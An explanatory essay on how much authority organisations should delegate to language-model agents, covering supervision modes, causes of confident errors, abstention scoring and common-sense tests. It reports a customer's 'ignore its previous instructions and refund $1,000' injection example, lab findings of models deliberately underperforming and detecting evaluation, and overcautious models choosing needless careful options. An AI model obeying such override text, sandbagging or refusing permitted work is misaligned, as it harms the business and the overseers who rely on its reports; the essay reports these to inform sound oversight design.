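# How much responsibility organisations should give language models

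## What an organisation hands over when it delegates to a language model

A language model is a program that developers train on large amounts of text to produce text. Companies, public bodies and professional firms now use language models for work that employees used to do, such as answering customers, writing software and drafting reports. Sometimes the model produces a draft that a person reads and corrects, and sometimes it makes a payment or emails a client and nobody checks until later, if at all. In both cases the organisation has delegated, which means it has handed over a task and some authority to decide how to do it. Much, but not all, of what managers have learned from delegating to people also applies to language models.

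### Language models and agents

Developers train a model in two stages. In the first, the model repeatedly predicts the next word, or fragment of a word, in a very large collection of text. After each prediction, the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers, typically billions of them, to make the fragment that actually followed a little more probable. A model at this stage can continue almost any text plausibly, but it makes a poor assistant because it may well follow a question with more questions.

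So the developers train it further, in a stage they call post-training. People, or other models standing in for them, rate its answers, and the software adjusts the model to give more answers like the highly rated ones. The model also attempts tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics problems or programs that must pass automatic tests, and the software strengthens whatever led to a pass. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on that year's International AI Safety Report, improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training. Neither stage teaches the model the current rules of a particular shop or hospital. The organisation has to supply those itself, usually as written instructions sent with each request.

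A simple chatbot replies to a message and stops, and a person takes any further action. An agent is a language model set up to take many steps towards a goal, using tools such as email, databases or a command line. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* classes software as an agent only if the language model controls the sequence of steps. Definitions vary, however. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), instead describes features that agents commonly share, namely a degree of independence in planning, deciding and acting over several steps.

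An agent works in a loop. The model only produces output, as a chatbot does, but when that output is a request to use a tool, such as looking up an order or sending a message, the surrounding software carries out the request and returns the result to the model. The model then produces its next step. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer, something fails, or the loop reaches a limit on the number of steps. The agent can only take actions that the surrounding software will carry out, which limits what an organisation delegates to it.

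### Task, authority, responsibility, accountability

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, argues that delegation involves not only dividing a job into parts but also assigning authority and responsibility, which brings in accountability for the outcome. People tend to use these three terms interchangeably in ordinary speech, so a small example helps to distinguish them.

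Suppose an online kitchen goods shop sets up an agent to answer refund requests. OpenAI gives refund approval as an example of work that suits agents, because it involves exceptions and context that fixed rules handle badly. A customer writes that a kettle stopped working five weeks after delivery. The shop's policy allows returns within thirty days, with an exception for faulty goods. The agent looks up the order, compares the dates with the policy, asks for a photograph, and then sends the money or refuses.

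The task is the looking up, comparing and replying, and the shop can hand all of it to the model. Authority is what the model may decide or do without asking. The shop has handed over some of that too, since no clerk chose to treat this kettle as faulty, and it decides how much to give. It might let the agent approve refunds of up to £50 alone and send larger ones to a clerk, which fits OpenAI's advice that large refunds should trigger human oversight until confidence in the agent's reliability grows.

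The shop can write such a limit into the model's instructions or build it into the payment tool, and IMDA prefers software limits for riskier actions. An example in OpenAI's guide shows why. A customer tells the agent to ignore its previous instructions and refund $1,000. Such a message might get round a limit that exists only in the instructions, but a payment tool that rejects any refund above £50 will reject this one whatever the model outputs. The shop should also limit how many £50 refunds one customer can collect.

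IMDA also distinguishes the range of actions an agent can take from its autonomy, which is how freely it chooses its own steps. An agent that follows a detailed script but has access to the company bank account has little autonomy and a great deal of authority. Several published scales try to grade autonomy.

Responsibility is the duty to see that a task is done properly. *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a September 2026 workshop paper by Mateescu, describes delegation as redistributing responsibility without removing it. In the shop, the clerk used to be responsible for judging each claim correctly. Now the head of customer service is responsible for the agent's limits and for reading enough of its decisions to know whether they are sound, and the people who built the agent are responsible for testing it. IMDA suggests a similar division,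 in which leaders define the permitted uses, product teams build, test and monitor, security staff look for weaknesses, and users report faults. The agent can check its own work, which one could loosely call responsibility, but somebody at the shop still has to judge whether those checks are good enough.

Accountability is the obligation of a person or organisation to explain an outcome and bear its consequences. If a shop's agent wrongly refuses four hundred claims, the shop has to give the customers an explanation and their money. The agent can generate an apology, but it has no wages, licence or reputation to lose. IMDA states that organisations and humans "remain accountable" for what their agents decide and do. How the law divides liability between the shop and its suppliers is a separate question.

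Tomašev and colleagues write of transferring accountability to whoever takes on the task, human or machine. They imagine markets in which an agent posts a financial stake before starting work, loses it if the work is bad, and cannot avoid the loss by blaming another agent that it hired. Such a scheme might work well, but the loss would fall on the person or company that put up the money. Each delegation would therefore transfer a claim on the agents' owners rather than make the agents themselves accountable.

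People who write about this often quote a line from a photograph of what seems to be an IBM document. It begins "A computer can never be held accountable" and concludes that "a computer must never make a management decision". Book and Sword's *Denial of Judgment and Responsibility* (2023) traces the image to a Twitter post of 17 February 2017. (The transcription there has "responsible" instead of "accountable".) Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, reports that the page came from internal training in 1979, that someone found it among their father's work documents, and that a flood destroyed the original in 2019. An IBM archivist searched for it several times without success, though branch offices apparently often produced material that never reached the archive. On IBM's own website, Bonderud (2025), in *AI decision-making*, credits the line to a 1979 training manual,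 but that may only repeat what was already circulating. The line is probably genuine, but the only public evidence is one photograph and the account of the person who posted it.

The line's premise still holds, but its conclusion follows only if whoever makes a decision must also answer for it. Organisations don't work that way. A shop, for example, answers to its customers for what a weekend clerk decides. The premise supports a more modest conclusion, that some identifiable person must answer for each kind of decision the model makes. Guy Pearce, a consultant whom Bonderud interviewed, explains why the person should be identifiable: "shared accountability often leads to no accountability". That person also needs the power to change the agent's limits or switch it off, because otherwise they are accountable in name only.

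### Three positions for a supervisor

The person who answers for the refunds, or a clerk working for them, can supervise the agent in three basic ways. They can approve each refund before it goes out. They can watch the agent at work, letting refunds go out unless they step in. Or they can check the results afterwards, perhaps by reading a sample of the week's decisions on Friday. Engineers often call the approver a "human in the loop" and the watcher a "human on the loop".

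These positions differ mainly in what has happened by the time a person notices a mistake. The approver can stop a wrong refund before any money moves. The watcher can stop it only by noticing in time, possibly within seconds. The Friday reader finds that the money has gone and must recover it or write it off, although a payment and an apology may still put right a wrong refusal. Checking afterwards therefore suits work whose mistakes do little harm or are easy to undo.

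Limited human attention makes it hard to recommend approval for everything an agent does. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many approval requests may start to grant them by habit. Most real arrangements are mixtures, and IMDA describes two that lie between approving everything and only auditing. In one, a person and an agent work together, and the person approves significant steps and can take over at any moment. In the other, the agent needs approval only when something fails or before critical steps, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount.

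People also drift from one position to another without formally deciding to. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and that the share rises with experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupt more often when something seems unusual, though The Decoder describes the difference as small. So these users moved from approving the agent's actions to monitoring them. A refund desk probably couldn't do this as easily, because programmers can usually undo a bad change to their code and are often watching when the agent makes it.

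### What carries over from managing people

In economics, a principal is someone who delegates work to an agent. The principal-agent problem is that the agent may have different goals from the principal, and often knows things about the work that the principal does not. A clerk who wants to get home may approve every claim because disputing them takes longer. The usual remedies are pay, inspection and the threat of dismissal, none of which works perfectly.

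Tomašev and colleagues think that most present-day AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda of this kind, but they add that in laboratory studies, advanced models have deliberately underperformed on tests and detected when someone was evaluating them. A more ordinary problem is that developers train a model towards whatever they can score, which is rarely quite what they want. If an agent's training favoured satisfied customers, generous refunds would score well whether or not the shop owed them. The agent would then act much like the clerk who wants to get home, even without a private motive.

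A model may also serve several principals at once. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, names three: Anthropic, the operators who build products on the model, and the users who type to it. In the refund case, the shop is the operator and the customer is the user, and they want opposite things. The shop writes the instructions, but the model already has a way, not chosen by the shop, of weighing the shop's wishes against the customer's.

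The other borrowed idea is span of control, the number of subordinates that one manager can oversee effectively. Tomašev and colleagues ask how many AI agents a human expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. They expect the answer to depend on the goal, the field and how much cost matters relative to reliability. The number of agents may be the wrong measure, since one agent can do the work of a whole department. Suppose a clerk needs two minutes to check a refund properly, and so can check 240 in an eight-hour day without breaks. If the agent handles 5,000 requests a day, more than 95 percent of its decisions go unchecked. With a second clerk, more than 90 percent still do. Tomašev and colleagues also point out that checking high-consequence tasks may cost so much that a human delegate is cheaper.

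### Why a model is not a junior employee

Managers often find it natural to treat a model as a new junior colleague who is capable and quick but needs clear instructions and can't yet be trusted with the company's money. Anthropic has a higher aim: Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to use judgment as experienced senior professionals are trusted to, though they admit that AI training "is still far from perfect". The junior colleague comparison is a reasonable rough guide to how much to check at the start, but it is misleading in several other respects.

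One difference between a junior employee and an agent is discipline. A junior who approves false claims risks a warning and then dismissal, and usually knows it. The shop can narrow an agent's permissions, rewrite its instructions or replace it with another model, but these are repairs, and the agent has no career for them to threaten. Another difference is that a junior may object to an odd order. Organisation theorists use the term "zone of indifference" for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without much thought. Tomašev and colleagues worry that for current models this zone includes almost anything that does not trigger a safety rule.

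A manager who explains to a junior why the kettle counted as faulty can expect the junior to remember, but a model may lose the correction when the conversation ends. In April 2024 Willison (2024) quoted Jason Clinton of Anthropic explaining that the model file never changes once loaded and that every running copy loads the same one. Developers can give an agent a memory of stored notes that the model receives again later, and the shop can add the correction to the standing instructions, but somebody has to make sure that the note exists and reaches the model when it is needed. In February 2026 Tomašev and colleagues described long-term memory as an open research problem and wrote that the prevailing approach does not readily support continual learning.

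If ten clerks read the same refund policy, some will read it correctly and the others will probably misread it in different ways, so their mistakes partly cancel out and a colleague may notice. Ten copies of one model run from the same file, so when given the same instructions they will tend to make the same mistake for every customer whose case fits the pattern, although their wording, and occasionally their decision, may vary. Tomašev and colleagues see the same danger across whole markets, where many organisations that rely on a few underlying models share a single point of failure. One corrected instruction can also reach every copy at once, which is hard to achieve with clerks, but the shop has to discover the error first.

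An organisation therefore has to decide which tasks to give a language model, how much authority to give it, and how to check its work. It has to make these decisions together. A shop can perhaps let an agent issue refunds of up to £20 all week and have someone read a sample of the cases on Friday. If the shop raises the limit to £2,000 but keeps the same Friday check, a mistake that every copy of the agent repeats could cost it a lot of money before anyone reads the first case.

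## Why language models make confident errors

A confident error is a false or unsupported statement that a model produces with no sign of doubt. People usually call it a hallucination when the content is entirely made up. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) describe asking three chatbots in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude gave the name of an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", all of which were wrong. None of the chatbots asked for context or said it didn't know, whereas a clerk at the kitchen goods shop who met an unfamiliar abbreviation would probably ask what it meant.

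The causes build up over a model's training, so this section covers them in the order they arise. They explain factual errors better than errors of judgment, in which a model has the facts but misses what matters about them.

### Learning from text

Training text contains plenty of falsehoods, and models reproduce some of them. But Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that a model which has only learned to predict text will get some kinds of fact wrong even if everything it learned from was true. (Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, and the 2026 paper is a later version of this one.)

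Their proof compares generating valid statements with judging whether a given statement is valid. Any generator can also be used as a judge, by counting a statement as valid if the generator assigns it a high probability. So if the training text gives a judge no way to tell true from false on some subject, a model can't reliably generate true statements on that subject either. This holds only if the model imitates the text well, since a model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors.

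To make this exact, take all the plausible statements on a subject and divide them into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. |V| and |E| are the sizes of the two sets. Now give the judge a test in which half the statements come from the training text, where all are valid, and half are errors picked at random. The judge accepts a statement if the model's probability of producing it is greater than 1/|E|. Call the share of the test that the judge gets wrong err_iiv (for "is it valid"), and call the probability that the model produces an error err. Then:

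err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements that the judge accepts and the total frequency of those statements in real text. It is a weak measure of calibration, like checking only that a weather forecaster's average predicted chance of rain matches the share of days on which it rained. Training on text pushes δ towards zero, because as long as δ is large, simply scaling those probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions.

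The factor of 2 comes from the two ways the judge can be wrong. If it accepts an error, the model produces that error with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice the error's share of the test. If it rejects valid statements, real text contains statements to which the model gives very low probabilities. The total probability the model gives to rejected statements is still within δ of their total probability in the text. The valid ones can account for at most 1/|E| each, or |V|/|E| altogether, so errors must account for the rest.

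Each person's birthday, for example, has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so even if "I don't know" counts as a second valid answer, |V|/|E| is only about half a percent. If the judge gets 10 percent of the birthday test wrong, the model must produce wrong birthdays at least 19 percent of the time, less δ. The judge will do badly because birthdays follow no pattern. A companion article for general readers, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), compares the problem to sorting photographs of pets by the pet's birthday. Models rarely misspell words, because spelling does follow patterns.

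Kalai and colleagues also estimate how many such errors to expect, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species that appear only once in the record, the chance that the next sighting will be of a new species is roughly 20 percent. In the same way, if 20 percent of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, then about 20 percent of birthday questions will concern people whose birthdays were not in the text, and the model should get at least about that share of birthday questions wrong. The full theorem subtracts a term that shrinks slowly as the training set grows, so the guaranteed minimum error rate in this example is 18 percent with 100 million training examples but only 8 percent with one million, again less δ.

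Much of the information an organisation needs to get right is arbitrary, like a person's birthday, and can't be learned from general patterns as spelling can. The guarantee terms of a discontinued kettle, for example, may appear on only one web page or on none.

Language models also make errors that missing facts don't explain. Most titles of books and articles appear many times in the training text because authors publicise their work, yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, and lawyers have filed some in court. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. A better model can avoid some errors of this kind. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, probably in part because it processes text in fragments several letters long. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before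 it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and got 1.

### Tests that reward a guess

Post-training removes many of these errors. Kalai and colleagues think the rest survive largely because of how developers score their models. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Guessing can therefore raise a model's score but never lower it, even when the chance of being right is as small as 1 in 365, as it is for a stranger's birthday. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests, and nine gave no credit for abstaining. On the tenth, WildBench, "I don't know" could score lower than an answer with factual errors.

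OpenAI compares two of its own models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong, and abstained on 1 percent. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong, and abstained on 52 percent. The older model ranks higher on accuracy, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

Some exam boards deal with this by deducting points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence level chosen by the examiner. If the probability of being right is p, a guess scores p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t) on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2.) If a model is 60 percent sure and its confidence is accurate, a guess scores 0.6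 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so it should abstain. At 80 percent, a guess scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average, so it should answer.

In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, stating the scoring rule in each one. The models abstained more as the penalty for wrong answers rose, but with a penalty of 3 or 9 points all four scored below zero, worse than if they had never answered. Organisations should probably tell a model how serious a mistake would be, but these results suggest that the model will still answer too often.

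As a simple remedy, the same researchers had each model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, with no scoring rule stated, the published scores imply that this cut wrong answers from about 28 percent of questions to about 9 percent. Right answers also fell, from 71 to 61 percent, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change.

This argument is about incentives, and OpenAI concedes that tests do not directly cause hallucinations. Training models under different scoring rules gives more direct evidence. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) reports early results from such a comparison, using two models with 1.7 billion parameters (a model's internal numbers) and one with 14 billion. During training, some versions earned 1 point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, while others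 lost points for errors. The researchers then tested every version on new questions from two collections, deducting points for errors, and the versions trained with a penalty scored higher in all six comparisons. That test favours models trained with a penalty, but the result does show that the scoring rule changes how often a small model guesses. Nobody has shown how much of the guessing in large commercial models comes from scoring rules.

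### Training on human ratings

A person who rates a model's answers often can't check them, and may prefer the one that sounds sure or that agrees with their own view. If so, training on ratings would make models more likely to do both. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, states that training on human feedback induces sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users and avoid contradicting them. It describes this as especially dangerous when a researcher wants criticism of an interpretation and gets agreement. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites work from 2024 that found sycophancy in five assistants then on the market. This is better evidence of how finished models behave than of what raters prefer, so the link between the two is still partly inferred. Replacing the raters with models may not help much, since model graders sometimes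 accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics.

Some evidence also suggests that reinforcement learning (the score-driven part of post-training) worsens calibration, the match between how sure a model is and how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues reprint two charts that OpenAI published in 2023 for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the model's probabilities matched its results well, so about 70 percent of the answers it gave a 70 percent probability were right. Afterwards the match was worse. The charts don't show how much of this change was due to raters, because reinforcement learning of any kind favours the answer that scores best over probabilities that reflect the model's uncertainty. Human feedback has also reduced some errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

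*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* points out that calibration is a property of internal probabilities that the user doesn't see, so even a well-calibrated model may give no warning. The shop's agent could assign a probability of 55 percent to one delivery date and 99 percent to another, and state both with the same certainty. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* that developers should make calibration a main target of training and design products that communicate confidence to whoever makes the decision. They regard confident hallucination as one of several forms of miscalibration, along with needless refusals and answers that are all alike.

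Calibration alone would not be enough. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that was always wrong and always reported 0 percent confidence would be perfectly calibrated.

### Errors about documents the model can read

The refund agent has the shop's returns policy in its instructions, so it doesn't have to remember it. It can still get the policy wrong, for instance by quoting a 28-day limit when the actual limit is 30. A summary may also contain a quotation that isn't in the article it cites. Researchers call such errors intrinsic hallucinations when they contradict the material in the request. Miscounting the letters of a word is another example.

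Web search and retrieval, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input, considerably reduce factual errors. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies showing this, but point out that the usual scoring still favours a guess when a search finds nothing decisive. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) describes further weaknesses: the input can hold only a limited amount of text, the search may rank the wrong documents highest, and the model's output may depend only loosely on the documents it receives.

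An organisation could train the model further on documents instead of supplying them with each request, but this carries its own risk. Kalai and colleagues cite an experiment by Gekhman and colleagues (2024) in which training a model on new information at first lowered its rate of hallucination and later raised it.

### Inside a model that should abstain

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed picture of what happens when a model answers a question that has no answer. The researchers tested ten openly available models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on open questions with no definite answer, questions about a passage that looked relevant but lacked the answer, and questions that needed several documents, one of which they had removed.

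Before a model produces the first word of a reply, it computes a score for every possible next fragment of text. The researchers took the highest score among fragments that begin an ordinary answer and subtracted the highest score among those that begin an abstention, such as "Insufficient evidence". A positive difference meant that the model was about to answer, and this matched what it did in 97.6 percent of cases. In random pairs of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the difference was larger for the answerable one about 81 percent of the time, so the models' internal state carried information about whether an answer existed. Yet the difference was positive for 27 percent of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11 percent for the best model to 41 percent for the worst.

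The team then turned individual components of each model up and down to see which affected the choice between answering and abstaining. Typically about 5 percent did. Components that promoted answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that promoted abstaining mostly acted later and were often too weak to reverse the tendency to answer that had already built up. Amplifying the answering components tenfold almost eliminated unnecessary abstentions, but amplifying the abstaining components a thousandfold did not prevent all answers to unanswerable questions.

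Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small separate program to read these components and decide whether the model should answer. It decided correctly 81.4 percent of the time, compared with 69.2 percent for the model's own scores, and it cut the share of answerable questions that went unanswered from 32 percent to under 13 percent. On two larger models, with 27 billion and 35 billion parameters, the gain on new question sets was about 6 points. The method doesn't address wrong answers to questions that do have an answer, which are probably the more common problem at a refund desk. It also needs access to the inside of the model, which a shop that rents a commercial model over the internet doesn't have.

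The main experiment by Terven and colleagues used answerable questions. It compared two ways of making Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, abstain at the right time. One was reinforcement learning with a penalty for errors. The other left the model unchanged and trained a separate selector, built from the same model, to judge each answer and either release it or replace it with "I don't know".

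The selector released answers to 30.9 percent of 2,000 TriviaQA questions, and 14.5 percent of those answers were wrong. A simpler filter, based on the original model's estimate of whether its answer was right, released answers to only 20.2 percent of the questions, and a larger share of them, 23 percent, were wrong. The reinforcement learning results varied too much between runs to support a conclusion. One difficulty is that this kind of training compares several sampled replies to the same question. If all of them attempt an answer, raising the penalty for errors lowers every reply's score by the same amount under the team's rule, so the comparison gives the model no signal to abstain.

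The selector did worse on NQ-Open, a second collection that nobody had adjusted it for. It released answers to fewer than 10 percent of the questions, 43 percent of those answers were wrong, and it scored slightly lower than if it had always abstained. Automatic grading exaggerates the errors somewhat, since a human check of 150 responses found 40 right answers that the software had marked wrong. But correcting those did not establish that the selector was better than always abstaining on NQ-Open. An organisation that buys or builds such a filter should test it on its own questions.

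### Whether confident errors are inevitable

The birthday theorem applies to a model that has only learned to imitate text, and Kalai and colleagues hold that hallucination is inevitable only for such models. They describe a program with a fixed list of questions and answers, a calculator, and the reply "I don't know" for everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would imitate ordinary text very poorly, so its δ would be large and the bound would not guarantee any errors. Post-training also moves commercial models away from imitating ordinary text, though much less far. The theorem therefore explains where many errors come from but can't predict how many a finished product will make. It also counts a long report with one false date as an error, just like a wholly invented report, and leaves out questions that are ambiguous without further context.

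Mohsin and colleagues disagree, and argue that every model must hallucinate. Their main proof lists all possible models and all possible questions. It then defines the correct answers so that the first model is wrong about the first question, the second model about the second, and so on, which makes every model wrong about something. They add that there are questions no program can reliably answer, such as whether an arbitrary piece of software will eventually stop running, and that programmers ask practical versions of this question.

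Much of the disagreement is about whether "I don't know" counts as a failure. In the proof by Mohsin and colleagues it does, because any output other than the defined answer counts as a hallucination. If abstaining is acceptable, a model can avoid the error by abstaining, but this makes it less useful. The proof also chooses its correct answers to defeat the models, so it doesn't show how often models would fail on customers' questions. Both sides accept that no model can answer everything correctly. In practice, an organisation needs to know how many wrong answers a model gives and how many questions it leaves unanswered to avoid them.

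### Error rates of current models

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of factual recall that counts wrong answers and abstentions separately. Its index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. When the test appeared in November 2025, the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. About a year later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 67 in the latest results from Artificial Analysis, which runs the test.

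News reports tend to quote the test's hallucination rate, which is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to get right, not among all questions. In June 2026, arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) listed rates from 28 percent for GLM-5.2 to 94 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, with GPT-5.5 at 86 percent. Voss's *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (2026) reported that by November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate of any model that answered at least 45 percent of the questions correctly. These figures can be combined with the accuracy scores that Artificial Analysis publishes to work out roughly what each model did with 100 questions.

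| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 (mid-2026) | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (late 2026) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (November 2026) | at least 45 | at most 2.3 | at most 53 | 4.2% |

Which model is better depends on how serious a mistake is. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67 points per 100 questions, while Gemini 4 Carbon is guaranteed only about 43. If a wrong answer loses nine times as many points as a right one gains, Claude Fable 5.2 falls to −29 and Gemini 4 Carbon scores at least 24, though the models might abstain more if the questions stated that penalty. A marketing team looking for ideas and a pharmacy checking doses could reasonably choose different models. The test measures recall, so error rates may be quite different when models work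 with documents and search tools.

A model's size is a poor guide to how well it abstains when it doesn't know the answer. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on questions about 200 species that do not exist, with the option of answering "NA". About a third of the replies contained invented information. The small model gpt-5-nano did best, with 0.5 percent, and another small model, llama-3.2-3b-instruct, did worst, with 92 percent. OpenAI had argued that a small model may recognise its limits more easily. For example, a model that knows no Māori can abstain from a question in Māori, but one that knows a little has to judge whether it knows enough.

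Models can also get easy questions wrong if they have to answer them many times. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures how often models get easy questions right on every attempt. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the best model, from a rival company, scored 92.4 percent. A person who tried each question only once would miss most of these errors. A model that handles refunds for a busy company would get the same simple question many times and would give some customers the wrong answer.

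## Why capable models still miss what a sensible employee would see

A model can have every relevant fact and still do something a sensible employee wouldn't. People usually call this weak common sense, a phrase that covers several faults with different causes. The agent at the kitchen goods shop could show four of them in one morning. A customer who has thrown away a broken kettle asks whether it is cheaper to return it by post or courier, and the agent compares prices without pointing out that there is nothing to send. Another customer wants a replacement kettle sent to a new address, and the agent recites the returns procedure, because most messages about faulty kettles are about returns. A café asks for the discount the owner agreed with it by phone, and the agent refuses because nobody wrote the agreement down. Then somebody writes that a kettle has scalded a child, and the agent offers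 a £20 voucher instead of passing the message to a person.

### Overlooking an unstated condition

*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) traces the best-known example to a Mastodon user called Kevin. In February 2026 he asked Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

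Felix Wunderlich of the software company Opper then put the question to 53 models. *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports that only 11 got it right on a single try. When each model answered ten times, five were right every time and 33 were wrong every time. The usual reason given for a wrong answer was that walking such a short way saves fuel. Many people get the question wrong too. Of 10,000 people who chose between the same two options, 71.5 percent correctly said drive, so the five best models did better than people did on average.

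Wunderlich argues that the failing models have learned to associate short distances with walking. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tested something close to this on seven openly available models. They measured how strongly each model favoured "walk" over "drive" at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, first for the car wash and then for a coffee shop, where nobody needs a car. The preference for walking faded with distance in much the same way on both trips, and the need to bring the car only lowered it by a roughly constant amount. In six of the models, that wasn't enough to outweigh a short distance, and they switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, answered correctly mainly because it barely favoured walking even for a coffee 10 metres away. All seven models treated the need for the car as one consideration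 among others, when it should have decided the answer.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder test of 1,145 requests that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or refuelling an electric car at a petrol station. Each request includes numbers that make it look like a calculation problem. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the twelve models tested, avoiding the trap in 54.8 percent of cases. GPT-5.5 avoided it in 45.5 percent, and eight models scored below 30 percent. The researchers selected requests that had already made a strong model fail, so these figures don't show how often models fail in ordinary work.

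GLM-5.1 mentioned the problem and then carried on with the impossible task in 44 percent of cases. Models that did this often answered correctly when the researchers asked about the same facts without the surrounding task. So the models could often state that a slotted spoon leaks, but they failed to act on that fact when the request seemed to call for arithmetic.

### Answering the familiar question

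The car-wash question is now famous, so a model may answer "drive" simply because it has learned that this is the right answer to such questions. Li and colleagues point out that changing one fact would expose this. If the person only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, walking is fine.

They built 100 everyday scenarios on this principle, each in two versions that differ by a word or two. In one scenario a couch, which is too heavy to carry, becomes a lamp. Let p_A be how often a model chooses the more careful option when the hidden condition applies, and p_R how often it chooses that option when the condition is gone. The score, which they call selectivity, is then

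S = p_A − p_R

A model that accounts for the hidden condition every time scores 1. A model that always recommends the careful option scores 1 − 1 = 0, although it would get full marks on an ordinary test containing only the first versions.

| | Careful option when needed (p_A) | Careful option when not needed (p_R) | Selectivity (S) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
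| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

All ten models in the study chose the careful option when it wasn't needed more often than they failed to choose it when it was. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a real need for caution, but it gave the careful answer to both versions of 19 scenarios. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher than the human raters, whose own score is somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the scenarios. At a refund desk, an overcautious model might demand a photograph of the damage from someone who only wants a copy of a receipt. That would do less harm than a wrong refund, but customers would notice.

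SimpleBench, a set of over 200 multiple-choice questions, covers a wider range of problems, including space and time, social situations and trick questions. The best score on an earlier version of the SimpleBench page was 41.7 percent, by OpenAI's 2024 model o1-preview. By November 2026 Claude Fable had reached 81.9 percent. The human baseline is 83.7 percent, but it comes from nine people who, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, answered only some of the questions. The remaining gap may therefore not mean anything.

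The best models therefore no longer make some of the old mistakes. They get the original car-wash question right and answer short trick questions about as well as people do. Cheaper models can still fail. In Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, a later poll of 35 models that included small ones, 22 still chose walking and 12 chose driving. An organisation that tests a large model and then runs a small one to save money could bring the old mistakes back.

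### Tasks with checkable answers

The same models can do things that hardly any employee could. Mollick (2026) mentions in *The Organizational AI Gap* that a mathematician working with Anthropic's newest model had just proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures how long a person would need to do the tasks that models can complete. That time had been doubling about every four months, and when METR added much longer tasks in November 2026, it found that the rapid growth continued.

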